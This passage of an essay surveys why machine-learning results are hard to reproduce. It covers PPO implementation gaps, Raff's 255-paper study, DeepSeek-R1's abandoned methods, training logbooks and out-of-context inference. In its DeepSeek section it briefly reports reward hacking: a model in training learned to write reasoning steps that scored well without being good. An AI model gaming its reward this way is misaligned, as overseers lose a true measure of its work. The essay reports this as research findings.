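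Practitioners have written down several checks. The ICLR Blog Track post recommends checking that every ratio ρ is exactly 1 in the very first update, when the old and new policies are the same. Any other value means that the program has recorded or rebuilt the probabilities wrongly. The KL divergence between successive policies should generally stay below 0.02. If it is much higher, the policy is changing too fast and there is probably a bug. When a trusted program exists, a researcher can run it and the new program with the same seed and compare their printed numbers step by step until the first one differs. The post's rule of thumb is that a sound PPO implementation should reach a score of about 400 on Breakout.

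Hundal, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations*, trained three respected PPO programs with the same hyperparameters on 56 Atari games. The three did equally well overall, but in nine games their scores differed significantly without any program reporting an error. In Atlantis, OpenAI's Baselines averaged about 2,088,000 points, while the other two averaged 881,000 and 946,000. In Double Dunk and Tennis, Baselines did much worse than the others.

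The group read the source code and found three differences that might explain the gaps. The programs used different functions to limit the size of each update, and only Baselines averaged its updates over several processes. The group switched off the limit in all three programs and trained again, then switched off the averaging as well. The gaps remained after each change.

The third difference was in the library that loads the Atari games, which is separate from the PPO code. Baselines used an older library than the other two. The newer one ended every game after 108,000 frames, or half an hour of play, while the older one let games run longer. When the group set the same limit in Baselines, its average score in Atlantis fell to 848,000, and its scores in Double Dunk and Tennis also became similar to the others'. At least part of the huge Atlantis score presumably came from extra playing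 time.

Six of the nine games still differed. With 56 games and the usual 5% threshold, nearly three would differ by chance, so some of the six may be noise. The difference in Chopper Command is probably real, because Baselines scored 914 after the correction and the other implementations scored more than 5,500. Hundal and colleagues had not found the cause of the remaining differences when they reported them to the developers.

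In Collins's terms, the frame limit was unrecognised knowledge. Nobody had chosen it for PPO, so nobody could have mentioned it in a paper. The group found it by reading code and testing each guess with one experiment. None of this requires talking to an expert, but each experiment takes computing time, and the group had working programs to compare. A researcher with a new algorithm has no second version to compare it with, so she depends more on the feel for oddities that Rahtz describes in *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper*.

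### An attempt at 255 papers

PPO may be an extreme case, since reinforcement learning is notoriously unstable. Raff covered much more of machine learning. He tried to reproduce 255 papers, published between 1984 and 2017, without using their authors' code, and he first attempted each between 2012 and 2017. He generally counted a paper as reproduced if he could confirm at least three quarters of its claims with his own code. He succeeded with 162 papers, or 63.5%.

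Raff reproduced 138 of the 192 papers that fully stated their hyperparameters or how they were chosen, but only 21 of the 55 that stated neither. He also graded each paper's readability by how many times he had to read it before he had written the whole algorithm. He reproduced all 45 papers that he needed to read only once, but only 14 of the 75 that took six or more readings.

Raff did not record why each attempt failed, but from memory he lists unclear notation, missing steps, formulas whose derivatives he had to work out himself, and "minor" details that made a big difference. He rarely suspected that the results were false. If he is right, most of his 93 failures happened because the papers described their methods poorly, although his memory of what went wrong is weaker evidence than his counts.

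For 50 papers, he wrote to the authors. He reproduced 22 of the 26 papers whose authors answered and one of the 24 whose authors did not. The most obvious explanation is that authors know something their papers leave out.

The gap has other possible explanations. Authors with sound results may have been more willing to reply, and Raff suggests that a reply may have encouraged him to keep trying. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* also mentions that large replication projects in other fields did not see a similar improvement when the original authors took part. However, Raff often wrote to ask about the kinds of omissions he lists, which supports the view that replies supplied missing information. The image-forensics case supports it too, since discussion with authors produced a specific missing step. But without knowing what the replies contained, we can't say how many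 of the 22 successes depended on new information.

The reply result also doesn't show that reproduction usually depends on private knowledge. Raff presumably wrote to authors mostly when he was stuck, and he reproduced 139 of the 205 papers whose authors he didn't contact. So a competent reader reproduced more than half of the whole sample from published material alone. The replies were necessary for at most the 22 papers he reproduced after receiving one, or 9% of the sample. A lack of private knowledge may also explain many of his 93 failures, but nobody has tested that.

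Raff attempted all the reproductions himself, so his success rate depends partly on his own expertise. He reproduced 27 of 28 papers on deep learning but none of the six Bayesian papers and none of the four on fairness, and he warns that he is not an expert in every area. Another reader might have had the opposite results. He did not choose the papers at random. Many described methods he wanted for his own software library, and some of these were so well known that he could consult lecture notes. He also excluded any paper whose code he had seen before reproducing it, which may have removed some of the hardest ones. These choices probably make his 63.5% success rate too high for a typical paper, though his gaps in expertise would have lowered it.

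Raff reproduced 92 of 136 papers with public code (68%) and 70 of 119 without it (59%), a difference that was not significant. He deliberately left the code unread, so the comparison measures how complete the papers were, not how useful the code was. Authors who share their code do not write noticeably more complete papers, and some may leave details out because they expect readers to look in the code.

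Raff reproduced none of the ten papers that needed a computing cluster, although he had access to one. If each of those papers had had the average chance of success, the probability of all ten failing would have been roughly 1 in 24,000. Raff suspects either that software for clusters was immature or that papers omit too much about how the machines work together. The second explanation would fit what Owen heard from the engineer who dealt with cluster faults.

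Ten papers and one man are a small sample, however. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* notes that other people reproduced two famous large systems, the Go program AlphaGo and the language model BERT, within months of their release. Organised teams with money and a strong reason to succeed may be able to recover details that an individual cannot.

### How long the successes took

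A simple count of successes treats a paper that took a weekend to reproduce like one that took years, so Raff (2021), in *Research Reproducibility as a Survival Analysis*, examined how long reproduction takes. He could recover start and end dates for 90 of his 162 successes from his reference manager and code history. Half took less than about 54 days, but the average was 219 because a few took much longer. His longest success took four and a half years, on and off.

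He borrowed a method that medical researchers use to study how long patients live. It estimates the rate at which a paper with features x gets reproduced after t days as

λ(t|x) = λ₀(t) · exp(β · x),

where λ₀ is a baseline shared by all papers and the weights β say how much each feature speeds things up or slows them down. The method can include the failures, as papers that nobody has reproduced *yet*. Raff did not know how long he had spent on those, so he entered each of them at 219 days. He got similar results when he used the median of 54 instead.

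Readability again had the clearest effect. The easiest papers to read were reproduced at about 4.5 times the baseline rate, and the hardest at about a quarter of it. This is partly circular, since a paper that Raff could turn into a program after one reading was always likely to be quick to reproduce. Released code was linked to faster reproduction, but the estimate was uncertain enough that there may be no effect. Raff had not read the code, so he suspects that its existence gave him more confidence to continue.

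The dates measure how long a project stayed open, not how many hours he worked on it, and he was often busy with other things. Still, they suit the frozen-model argument better than a simple pass or fail, because its third premise is about the effort required, and many of these papers contained enough for a patient person to fill in the rest by trial and error. An AI agent attempting the same thing could work day and night, but each trial would use computing power.

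### What code release and checklists have changed

In 2019 NeurIPS, the largest machine-learning conference, introduced three measures to address these problems. It asked researchers to share the code for accepted papers with new algorithms, but did not require them to. It invited volunteers to reproduce accepted papers. It also required every author to fill in a checklist about matters such as hyperparameters, error bars and how the experiments were run.

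After authors were asked to submit code, the share of accepted papers that came with it rose from less than half in 2018 to 74.4% in 2019. Reviewers said they had looked at the code in 2,255 of the 5,298 reviews for which it was available. Volunteers signed up to reproduce 173 papers, and the organisers reviewed 84 of their reports. Of the reviewers, 34% found the checklist answers useful. On 36% of submissions, authors had answered that error bars did not apply to their results, two years after Henderson and colleagues had shown how much random seeds can matter. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research*, written by the organisers, reports no conclusive evidence that the code request, the reproduction effort or the checklist had made papers better.

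These studies are now dated. The newest papers Raff tried to reproduce are from 2017, and researchers today have better libraries and can ask a language model to explain an unclear formula. But the 2025 work on PPO suggests that public code has shifted the problem more than solved it, because programs for the same algorithm can perform very differently. Hundal and colleagues tested five popular PPO programs, using about 10,000 GPU-hours. Three beat a professional human player in half of their trials, and the other two did so in less than 15%.

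Hundal's group suspected bugs in the two weak programs, and bugs are the most likely explanation. But the developers of Tianshou, one of the two, had earlier reported a score of about 400 on Breakout, which is typical of a sound PPO implementation, so Tianshou could evidently do well under some version or settings. A setting with the same name may do slightly different things in two programs.

Researchers still treat such programs as interchangeable. Hundal and colleagues found 16 papers that did so at the 2023 NeurIPS and ICML, another leading conference, well after the checklist was introduced. They then repeated part of a study by Islam and colleagues that had recommended settings for a third algorithm, DDPG. Islam's group had followed good practice by reporting their hyperparameters and choice of program in detail. When Hundal's group tested three of the recommendations with a different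 DDPG program, two no longer held. They used only five runs per setting, so luck may partly explain this. Still, the result suggests that complete reporting helps a reader repeat an experiment with the same program much more than it helps them judge whether the findings hold with another.

A checklist could not have revealed the frame limit, because authors can only report choices they know they have made. Public code did help, since Hundal's group could read all three programs and find the difference without asking anyone. Readers can also ask questions in a code repository, as in the image-forensics case. Raff had emailed his questions to authors, and nobody else could read the answers. Later readers can find an exchange in a public repository, and a language model may eventually train on it.

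## Failed directions, training logs and trade secrets

The reproduction studies all started from methods that already worked. A researcher choosing what to try next also wants to know which ideas others have tried and dropped, and the literature is a poor guide to that.

### Why failures go unpublished

Reviewers of machine-learning papers tend to judge a new method by whether it beats the best existing score on a standard test. *Position* (Karl, Kemeter and colleagues, 2024) argues that this score has become an easily measured stand-in for a paper's worth. When a method falls short, its inventors often abandon it without writing it up because they expect a rejection. A paper showing that a respected method does worse than people thought has a better chance of acceptance, so the unpublished results are mostly new ideas that didn't work. *Reproducibility* (2025) adds that writing up a failure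 takes time away from other work and earns few citations.

Some venues accept negative results. NeurIPS has hosted a workshop called I Can't Believe It's Not Better, but an online journal for negative results in language processing and machine learning had become inactive by 2024. Karl and colleagues compare the field to a reinforcement-learning program that never gets negative feedback. Groups spend computing power on ideas without finding out that others have already tried them.

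The size of the gap is hard to measure because the evidence is missing by definition. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, reviewed one small area, the use of machine learning to solve equations for fluid flow. They found that 60 of the 76 articles claiming to beat a standard numerical method had used a weak method for the comparison. According to Lee (2026), in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*, the review covered 82 articles, so only six made no such claim. Lee also cites a comparison from psychology, in which 96% of results were positive in ordinary papers, but 44% were positive when journals had promised to publish whatever the outcome.

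Lee thinks this filtering used to be reasonable, because finding a record of someone else's failure took more effort than repeating it. A language model can search such records in seconds, so they would now be worth keeping. Lee also suggests that senior scientists' judgement is good because they have spent years absorbing unpublished failures, which would make failed attempts central to the frozen-model argument. But the essay reports no experiments, and Lee concedes that a model may not benefit from written failures as people do from living through them.

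Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science Walking*, tries to put a number on the bias that a model inherits from its reading. The "null result gap" is

Δ = Pr(presented as a success | published) − Pr(true | published),

where "true" includes findings that replicate. In psychology, if about 92% of published hypotheses appear as successes and 36% replicate, Δ is 0.56. Chauhan gives no figure for machine learning, and Raff's success rate can't supply one, because a paper he failed to reproduce may still have been right. The measure also leaves out the failures that matter most here. Both terms count only published hypotheses, so an idea that a laboratory dropped without writing it up has no effect on Δ at all.

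If an obvious idea has been around for ten years and no one has reported a success, a well-read researcher can sometimes infer that someone has probably tried it and failed. A language model could in principle make the same inference, but there are also no reported successes for ideas that nobody has thought of.

### What DeepSeek gave up on

In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a language model that wrote out long chains of reasoning before answering and was much better at mathematics and programming than earlier models. OpenAI named reinforcement learning as the main technique but published no technical report, so other groups had to guess the rest. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as well as o1. Unusually, its paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), includes a short account of two approaches that had failed early in the project.

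One of DeepSeek's failed directions was the process reward model, a second network that scores each step of a solution. If training rewards only the final answer, a solution with thirty good steps and one slip gets no reward. Scoring each step should give the model in training much more feedback. But DeepSeek found it hard to define a step in general reasoning, and harder to judge whether a given step was right. Automatic labels might not be good enough, and people couldn't label enough steps by hand. The model in training also learned to write steps that scored well without being good, a problem known as reward hacking. Retraining the scorer to keep up took more computing power than the method's benefits justified.

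The other was Monte Carlo tree search, which helped the Go program AlphaGo choose its moves. For a reasoning problem, the root of the tree is the question and each branch is a possible next step. A value model estimates how promising each partial solution is. The program extends the promising branches and uses what it finds to revise its estimates. DeepSeek trained both the reasoning model and the value model on the answers the search found, hoping that each round would improve the next.

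This works for board games, but a language model has far more possible continuations than a chess player has moves. DeepSeek limited how far the search could extend each node, and the model could then get stuck on solutions that were only locally optimal. Every step of the search also depended on a value model, and a good one was hard to train.

DeepSeek ended up with something simpler, a variant of PPO called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes 16 answers to each question, and fixed rules check whether each is correct and properly laid out. The advantage of answer i is

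A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards),

so an answer counts as good if it did better than the model's other attempts at the same question. This removes the need for PPO's value network. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the first version of the model went from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

For the first stage of R1's reinforcement learning, DeepSeek set the clipping range ε to 10, which would surprise anyone who had learned PPO with an ε of 0.2. With ε at 10, training kept rewarding the model for making a good choice more likely until that choice was eleven times as likely as before. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that a low value blocked learning from many tokens and a high one risked instability.

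### The open copies of o1

While DeepSeek kept its methods private, other groups tried the approaches it rejected. *Scaling of Search and Learning* (Zeng, Cheng and colleagues, December 2024) compared ten open attempts to copy o1. Five used a process reward model, Monte Carlo tree search or both.

| Attempt | Process reward model | Tree search in training | Tree search when answering |
|---|---|---|---|
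| *O1 Replication Journey* (2024) | Yes | Beam search, a simpler method | No |
| Open-Reasoner | Yes | No | Yes |
| Slow Thinking with LLMs, part 1 | No | No | Yes |
| Marco-o1 | No | Yes | Yes |
| o1-coder | Yes | Yes | No |

Four of the five papers used, in training, one of the methods that failed for DeepSeek. The fifth, Slow Thinking with LLMs, used tree search only to answer questions, and DeepSeek agreed that search can help there if a good value model already exists. Zeng and colleagues guessed, by analogy with AlphaGo's successor, that o1 had learned from search. A language model trained on that autumn's public discussion would probably have recommended tree search too.

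DeepSeek's two paragraphs might have saved these groups some months, although at least one group changed its approach without them. *O1 Replication Journey* built trees of reasoning steps and scored each step between 0 and 1. By November, *O1 Replication Journey -- Part 2* (2024) had turned to distillation, which it called a "shortcut", and trained a model on reasoning obtained from o1-mini, a smaller version of o1. Distillation was cheaper and more reliable.

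*DeepSeek-R1* warns that its failures do not show that the approaches cannot produce good reasoning models. In September 2025, *DeepSearch* put tree search back into reinforcement learning, choosing which branch to extend by comparing unfinished branches across the whole tree instead of working down from the root as usual. The most useful part of DeepSeek's account is therefore its reasons for abandoning the approaches, because later researchers can ask whether those reasons still apply. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) charts how research projects developed, and its graph of R1 can include the two abandoned approaches because DeepSeek recorded why it had left them.

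### Logbooks and playbooks

A few groups have published logbooks from their training runs. *ML Engineering* (2024), an online guide, collects public logbooks and recommends them as one of the best sources on unstable training. The best known is Meta's, for OPT-175B, a copy of GPT-3 that the company trained on 992 graphics processors in late 2021. *OPT-175B*, a page of notes on the model, describes a 114-page logbook by the engineers on call to keep the run going. Meta's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* says the company released its notes so that other researchers could build on the work more easily.

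*OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) reports that hardware failures caused at least 35 manual restarts in two months. Sometimes the loss also rose and did not come back down. The program multiplied the loss by a scaling factor to stop very small numbers from being rounded to zero, and this factor tended to collapse when this happened. The engineers learned to return to an earlier saved copy of the model, lower the learning rate and continue. They chose a copy from a point where the factor was still at least 1 and after which the signals in the model's last layer would shrink. They also tried a simpler optimiser, but progress soon stalled and they switched back.

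A beginner could follow the rule about restart points without having seen a run fail. In Collins's terms, the engineers had turned part of an ostensive skill, the ability to recognise a healthy run, into codified knowledge. In 2023, Google researchers did something similar for a less urgent part of the job by posting a guide to tuning hyperparameters.

Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) covers the training of SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters. The company complains that published reports "only show what worked", and it describes an expensive mistake of its own. It had split each layer of the model across several processors, which should each have had a different random seed, but a bug gave them all the same one. The program ran normally and the model kept learning, but after a trillion tokens the model was worse than the team expected. According to *Smol Training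 Playbook Reading Note* (2025), the team fixed the bug by adding each processor's number to the seed and had to restart the run from the beginning.

Once somebody has described this bug, anyone can check for it. The team noticed it only because they had a good idea of how well such a model should be doing by then, and that knowledge is harder to pass on. *What training a world-class LLM looks like* attributes the discovery to careful comparison. Someone training an unfamiliar kind of model would have had less to compare it with.

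Other lessons in the playbook are counterintuitive. For example, adding scientific papers from arXiv to the training data can make a small model worse, apparently because their style is so narrow. Hugging Face also advises teams to start from a proven design and "Never change anything unless you've tested that it helps." This limits the damage from unpublished failures, because each default in a popular design has held up in many experiments, and a team that copies it benefits without knowing what the alternatives were. The protection is weaker for teams that depart from the design, as research usually requires.

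Marin, an open laboratory for training language models, goes furthest by posting its experiments publicly as they happen, including the mistakes. When the loss of its 32-billion-parameter model kept jumping upwards, outsiders could watch and offer advice. As Marin recalls, some people said the run was doomed, some hedged and some thought the spikes looked acceptable. Marin reports that it tried several standard remedies, such as capping the size of each update more tightly, but none made a big difference. The team noticed that an unusually large update to the weights always came just before a spike.

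These people could all see the same curves, and many of them presumably had experience of large runs, yet they couldn't agree on what the spikes meant. This suggests that learning to read a loss curve is hard partly because experts sometimes don't know what it means, and not only because they keep their knowledge to themselves.

### Why a log is not yet a lesson

Readers can draw the wrong lesson even from a complete log. Marin's *Selected Experiment Reports* includes the one-line conclusion that a penalty called z-loss can prevent exploding logits, the model's raw scores for possible next tokens, late in the final phase of training. From this, a reader can learn the problem, when it occurs and a remedy. Another conclusion is that the Llama 3 tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, "is the best". A reader who saw only that line would not know which tokenizers it was compared with or whether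 the result would hold for, say, a model trained on Finnish text.

Failures need even more explanation, since an idea can fail because it is wrong or because somebody tested it badly. Lee would sort failures into flawed attempts, sound experiments with a negative result, and cases where nobody can tell which it was. In machine learning many failures must belong to the last group, because a bug often shows up only as a low score.

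*DeepSeek-R1* reports that DeepSeek first tried reinforcement learning on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, and neither improved on AIME. Both began to repeat themselves as their answers got longer. Models with 32 billion parameters or more did improve, and the paper advises researchers to use large ones. In a separate experiment in the same paper, however, Qwen2-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics, scored 22.3% on AIME after reinforcement learning, compared with 7.9% for the developer's own instruction-tuned version. What a model had already learned may have mattered as much as its size, and a log entry that recorded only "7B failed" would leave this out.

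Air Street Press' *AI needs science’s search history* raises a further difficulty, which statisticians call the selective labels problem. If a laboratory considers five experiments and runs one, its records contain one outcome and four blanks. A model trained on many such records can learn to choose as the laboratory chose, but it can't learn whether those choices were good, because the records don't show how the rejected options would have turned out. It may also treat a local constraint as a general rule. If a laboratory never used a certain microscope because it didn't own one, the model may infer that using the microscope is a bad idea.

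Training logs have the same gap. When the OPT engineers went back to an earlier copy and lowered the learning rate, they could no longer find out whether the run would have recovered without those changes. Marin provides some of the missing evidence, because its team let many spikes pass and the model usually recovered quickly. However, Google's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) describes the spikes as persistent after about 70,000 steps. The two models also differed in size, data and hardware, so an engineer can't determine from their logs how long to wait before intervening.

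Air Street Press suggests recording each decision before its outcome is known. The record would list the available evidence, every option considered, the expected result and cost of each, the choice and the reason for it. Someone would later add what happened and how it changed the scientist's mind. Air Street Press also suggests that laboratories sometimes pay to run their second choice. Both are unusually easy in machine learning, because logging takes little effort and a second run of a small experiment needs only some computing time. But laboratories are unlikely to fund their second choice when a run costs millions.

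Early results suggest that well-made records of failure help AI systems. In *Negative Knowledge as Failure-aware Shared Memory for AutoResearch* (Wang, 2026), one agent turned each failed attempt into a short record with a fixed format, and a second agent had to adopt or reject each record before proposing its next experiment. On research problems about differential equations, agents with these records solved new tasks that every agent without them failed, and records from one problem also helped with another. But the failures came from the agents themselves, so the test doesn't show that a human laboratory's messier notes would work as well.

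The number of records needed may be modest. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) reviews work on predicting chemical reactions. For one type of reaction, almost 45,000 of 75,600 recorded examples used the same reagent, and training on data with that much repetition raised prediction error by about 30%. A few thousand varied examples, including some failures and near-failures, improved predictions substantially. If machine learning is similar, a few hundred thousand logs of nearly identical successful runs could be less useful than a much smaller, more varied set that includes failures.

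### What the leading laboratories keep back

The laboratories with the most experience of large training runs are becoming more secretive. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its staff to publish. Seven current and former scientists told the newspaper about stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes the report on a six-month embargo for "strategic" papers about generative AI. One researcher could not imagine the company today publishing its 2017 paper on the transformer, which introduced the design behind almost all current language models.

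A six-month embargo delays knowledge only briefly, but the other reported restriction may do more lasting harm. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* recounts researchers' claims that DeepMind had held back work in which Google's own models did badly, along with work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Such negative results were already the least likely to be published. In June 2026, The Information was still describing a move by frontier companies to publish less of their research.

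People carry some of this private knowledge with them when they change jobs, and companies pay large sums to hire them. The Information reports that Noam Shazeer, whose work underpins much of today's generative AI, returned to Google in 2024 as part of a $2.7 billion deal with his start-up, Character.AI. In June 2026 he left for OpenAI. According to Fortune, Anthropic's chief executive said in August 2025 that his employees were turning down offers of $100 million from Meta.

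These prices suggest that the best researchers have something a company can't get by reading papers. That could be unwritten knowledge, but a company may be paying for someone who solves new problems quickly or attracts other good people, or paying to keep that person away from a rival. The Google deal also involved a whole start-up. If the buyer mainly wanted a few secrets, the new employee could explain most of them in the first month, so a price that high makes more sense for judgement that will still be useful when the secrets are out of date.

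However, secrecy gave OpenAI only a short lead. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) describes DeepSeek's R1 as the first open-source model to match o1, and R1 came out four months after OpenAI announced o1. R1 did slightly worse on the 2025 AIME, which took place after DeepSeek had trained it, solving 75% of the problems while o1 solved 80%.

A rival can close such a gap without recovering the know-how. Distillation copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers, and the copier may never learn how the original developer produced them. DeepSeek's experiment on Qwen2-Math-7B partly tested whether reinforcement learning could work without such copying. That model came out in August 2024, before o1, so it could not have learned o1's style of reasoning from text online, but reinforcement learning still improved it a great deal. At least part of the method could therefore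 be rediscovered.

OpenAI had also given its competitors a valuable hint by announcing that reinforcement learning was the main technique and that performance kept improving with more of it, so they knew the direction was worth months of work. R1 is a single case from early 2025, from a well-equipped team that had the resources to be wrong about process rewards, tree search and small models before it found what worked. An AI system without the private knowledge might also find what works, but it would need to be allowed a similar number of failed experiments.

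## How a model trained on text can learn what no text states

Under the second premise of the frozen-model argument, pretraining gives a model only what its text states or implies. Text could imply a great deal, because a model may use less formal writing, code, or a combination of many documents to recover some of what papers leave out.

### Informal text

When people can't reproduce a result and ask about it in a code repository, the reply may include the missing step, as it did for the image-forensics paper. A commit message, the short note a programmer attaches to a code change, can give the reason for a setting when the finished program shows only the setting itself. Lecturers warn students about the parts of a method that tend to go wrong, and transcripts of some lectures end up online. A person has to know where to look for these remarks, but a model may have learned from them during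 pretraining.

Predicting such text may also teach a model to diagnose faults. Suppose a thread opens with a complaint that a PPO program scores only 100 on Breakout, and a later post identifies the bug. To give the later post a high probability, a model has to infer the likely causes from the symptom. Training on thousands of such threads favours weights that enable this inference.

Threads mostly cover popular public code, however, because that is what outsiders run, so they are unlikely to help with a program that only one laboratory uses. Some answers are wrong, and some threads end when the person who asked reports having fixed the problem and doesn't say how. A crucial remark that appears only once has little influence on the weights, since the training loss adds up errors over every token and the remark contains only a few tokens. Developers seldom say how much informal text they train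 on, so outsiders can't easily tell how much of a model's skill comes from it.

### Code as a record of choices

A program has to give every setting a value, even if that value is just a library's default. A model trained on thousands of programs can learn which values are usual and which go together, even if no one has justified those choices in print.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Papers Don't Tell You*, tested how much conventions of this kind help. They built PaperRepro, an agent that reads a paper and writes a program to reproduce its results. They borrowed Collins's three labels but defined each by what the agent needs beyond the paper to get a choice right. A choice is relational if the code of the cited papers is enough, somatic if the agent must also run its own program and look at the results, and collective if the agent must compare many programs from the same area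 and their results.

These definitions are easier to test than Collins's, but they leave out the hardest cases. Under them, a choice that no public code or run reveals doesn't count as tacit knowledge. A perfect score would therefore show that the agent had recovered everything recoverable, which could be much less than what the original researchers knew.

To collect conventions, Li and colleagues sorted 191 papers into clusters with similar programs. The agent reproduced the papers in each cluster, and a language model looked for recurring patterns. The system saved a pattern only if it appeared in about half or more of the cluster's papers and improved the reproduction of a separate set of papers. For programs that recommend products from pictures and text, the first pass produced mundane engineering rules, such as keeping all the data on the same device, the second produced training tricks,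 and the third produced broader advice about simplifying the design.

The test used 40 newer papers on recommendation, time series and graphs. If the official program scores P and the agent's program scores Q, the gap between them is

|P − Q| / max(P, Q),

and a program that doesn't run counts as a gap of 100%. The full system had an average gap of 10%. Without the collected conventions, the gap rose from 11% to 37% on recommendation papers and from 10% to 39% on time series. Part of that increase may have another cause, because removing the conventions probably also removed a final round of revision.

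The result suggests that public code contains a lot of what papers omit, but that pretraining alone may not be enough for a model to use it. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, which had presumably seen a great deal of public code, and a written list of conventions still made a large difference. When Li and colleagues gave such lists to other models, results improved by 9% to 13% on average, even where a smaller model had compiled the list for a larger one. Perhaps pretraining had not taught the models these conventions, or perhaps it had and they failed to apply them without a reminder. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, though the second problem would be easier to fix.

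Code also shows only that a choice is common, not whether it helps. A model trained on copies of the original PPO program will tend to reproduce the program's second kind of clipping, even though it is harmful.

### Rules that no single document contains

Every program that follows a convention shows it, but some facts are visible only when a reader puts many documents together. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested whether a language model can learn such a fact. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5, a pretrained model, by training it further on a small, specialised set of texts. The texts gave distances between well-known cities and a place called "City 50337", which was really Paris. None of them named Paris, and every known city was at least 2,000 kilometres away, so the model could not identify Paris from a nearby city.

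A person with a globe could solve this puzzle. One distance puts the mystery city somewhere on a circle, a second leaves at most two points, and a third usually decides between them. After training, Treutlein and colleagues asked the model to name the city without showing it any of the distances or letting it work through the problem in writing. Across ten trained models and five hidden cities, the answer was right 56% of the time. The models could also use what they had inferred. When they had to pick the local food from a list that included dishes from neighbouring countries, they gave the right one an average probability of 57%.

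The model presumably made the inference because linking the strange name to what it had already learned about Paris in pretraining was the easiest way to predict thousands of distances. *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs*, a primer on the researcher Owain Evans's website, likewise suggests that some of the reasoning in such cases happens during training, as the model finds a way to compress its data.

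Results on the other tasks were mixed. Models that had seen only inputs and outputs of a hidden function could often write its definition if it was as simple as x + 14, but struggled with more complicated ones. Models that had seen only single flips of a biased coin could give some indication of the bias. Distinguishing a 70% chance of heads from an 80% chance with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips, so the models must have combined evidence from many examples. When the training data mixed two functions and named neither, the models did poorly, though better than chance. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both attempted.

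Treutlein and colleagues also put up to 200 of the documents into GPT-3.5's prompt, which worked less well than training on them. If the same is true of laboratory records, a frozen model that could only read a company's old logs might miss patterns it would have learned by training on them. But the experiment did not let the model reason in writing, and GPT-3.5 is now very old. A current model that can work through the distances step by step would probably identify Paris without being trained on the documents.

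The bigger doubt is whether ordinary pretraining data contains enough evidence. The model saw about 5,000 statements about each hidden city, all in much the same form. An unwritten trick in machine learning might affect a few dozen papers and programs, scattered among millions of unrelated ones. Treutlein and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary pretraining data could make this sort of inference harder, though they think the data's variety might also help.

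A model can sometimes work out an unstated fact from just two documents. *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs* gives the example of a model asked who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. The model named Camilo José Cela, although it had to answer immediately and had probably never seen anyone make that connection. Similarly, a paper might name the program it used, and a forum post might give that program's real default setting. A model that combines the two can fill in the setting the paper omitted.

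Debugging needs a different kind of inference, from an odd result to a cause that the researcher has only read about. Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, tested something similar with three invented chatbots. They trained GPT-4o on descriptions of each chatbot, for example that Pangolin always answers in German, but not on examples of its conversations. They then showed GPT-4o a few answers typical of one chatbot, presented as GPT-4o's own, and asked the model its name. It reliably recognised only Pangolin. For Axolotl, which uses words that begin with vowels, seeing the answers made the correct name less likely. The model was better at describing how it had been behaving than at connecting the behaviour with the right name. A model with the same weakness might identify a loss curve as strange but fail to connect it with the blog post that explains why.

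Models also infer things that aren't true. Betley, Cocola and colleagues, in *Weird Generalization & Inductive Backdoors*, fine-tuned a model to use outdated names for birds. It then behaved as if it were living in the 19th century in conversations that had nothing to do with birds, and cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention. No training example stated the period the names came from, but the model inferred it and applied it far too widely. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, argue that a single mechanism produces both the useful inferences and the false ones. In their mathematical analysis, a model learns to link a fact with its apparent implications from few examples, whether one causes the other or they merely occur together. Many settings in machine-learning code occur together because people copied them from the same program, so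 a model could easily infer that there is a good reason to combine them when there isn't.

### Ten missing choices

Suppose a paper omits ten choices and a model has to guess them all. If it guesses each correctly with probability p, and the guesses are independent, it gets all ten right with probability p¹⁰, which is about 11% when p is 0.8 and about 60% when p is 0.95. A modest improvement at guessing conventions therefore makes the model more than five times as likely to get all ten right.

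Now suppose that nine of the choices are conventional but the tenth is unusual, and the model has only a 20% chance of guessing it.

| Chance of guessing each choice | Average number right | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 for all ten | 8.0 | 11% |
| 0.95 for all ten | 9.5 | 60% |
| 0.95 for nine, 0.2 for one | 8.75 | 13% |
| 1 for nine, 0.2 for one | 9.2 | 20% |

If one of the ten choices is unusual, a model that is very good at conventions is hardly more likely to get all ten right than a mediocre model is when every choice is conventional. Even perfect knowledge of the other nine would raise its chance to only 20%.

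In practice, a model's guesses are not independent. It may get eight settings right because it recognises which public program a team started from, or all eight wrong because it picks the wrong program. This can make complete success much more likely than multiplying the probabilities would imply. With p at 0.8, the chance would be 80% if the guesses always succeeded or failed together. But the chance of complete success can never exceed the chance of getting the hardest choice right, so one unusual choice still limits the model to 20%.

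The calculation also treats every choice as essential. Andrychowicz and colleagues found that many of PPO's choices hardly affect the score, so a model might get several wrong and still reproduce a result. Its success then depends on whether the unusual choice matters. It may well matter, since researchers often depart from a default because it didn't work for them.

Pretraining can teach a model a field's conventions, but not unpublished departures from them. For example, DeepSeek used a clipping range of 10, while a model that had learned from PPO programs would probably have suggested about 0.2. DeepSeek published its value, so later models can learn it. Had the company kept it secret, knowing PPO better would have made a model more confident in its wrong guess.

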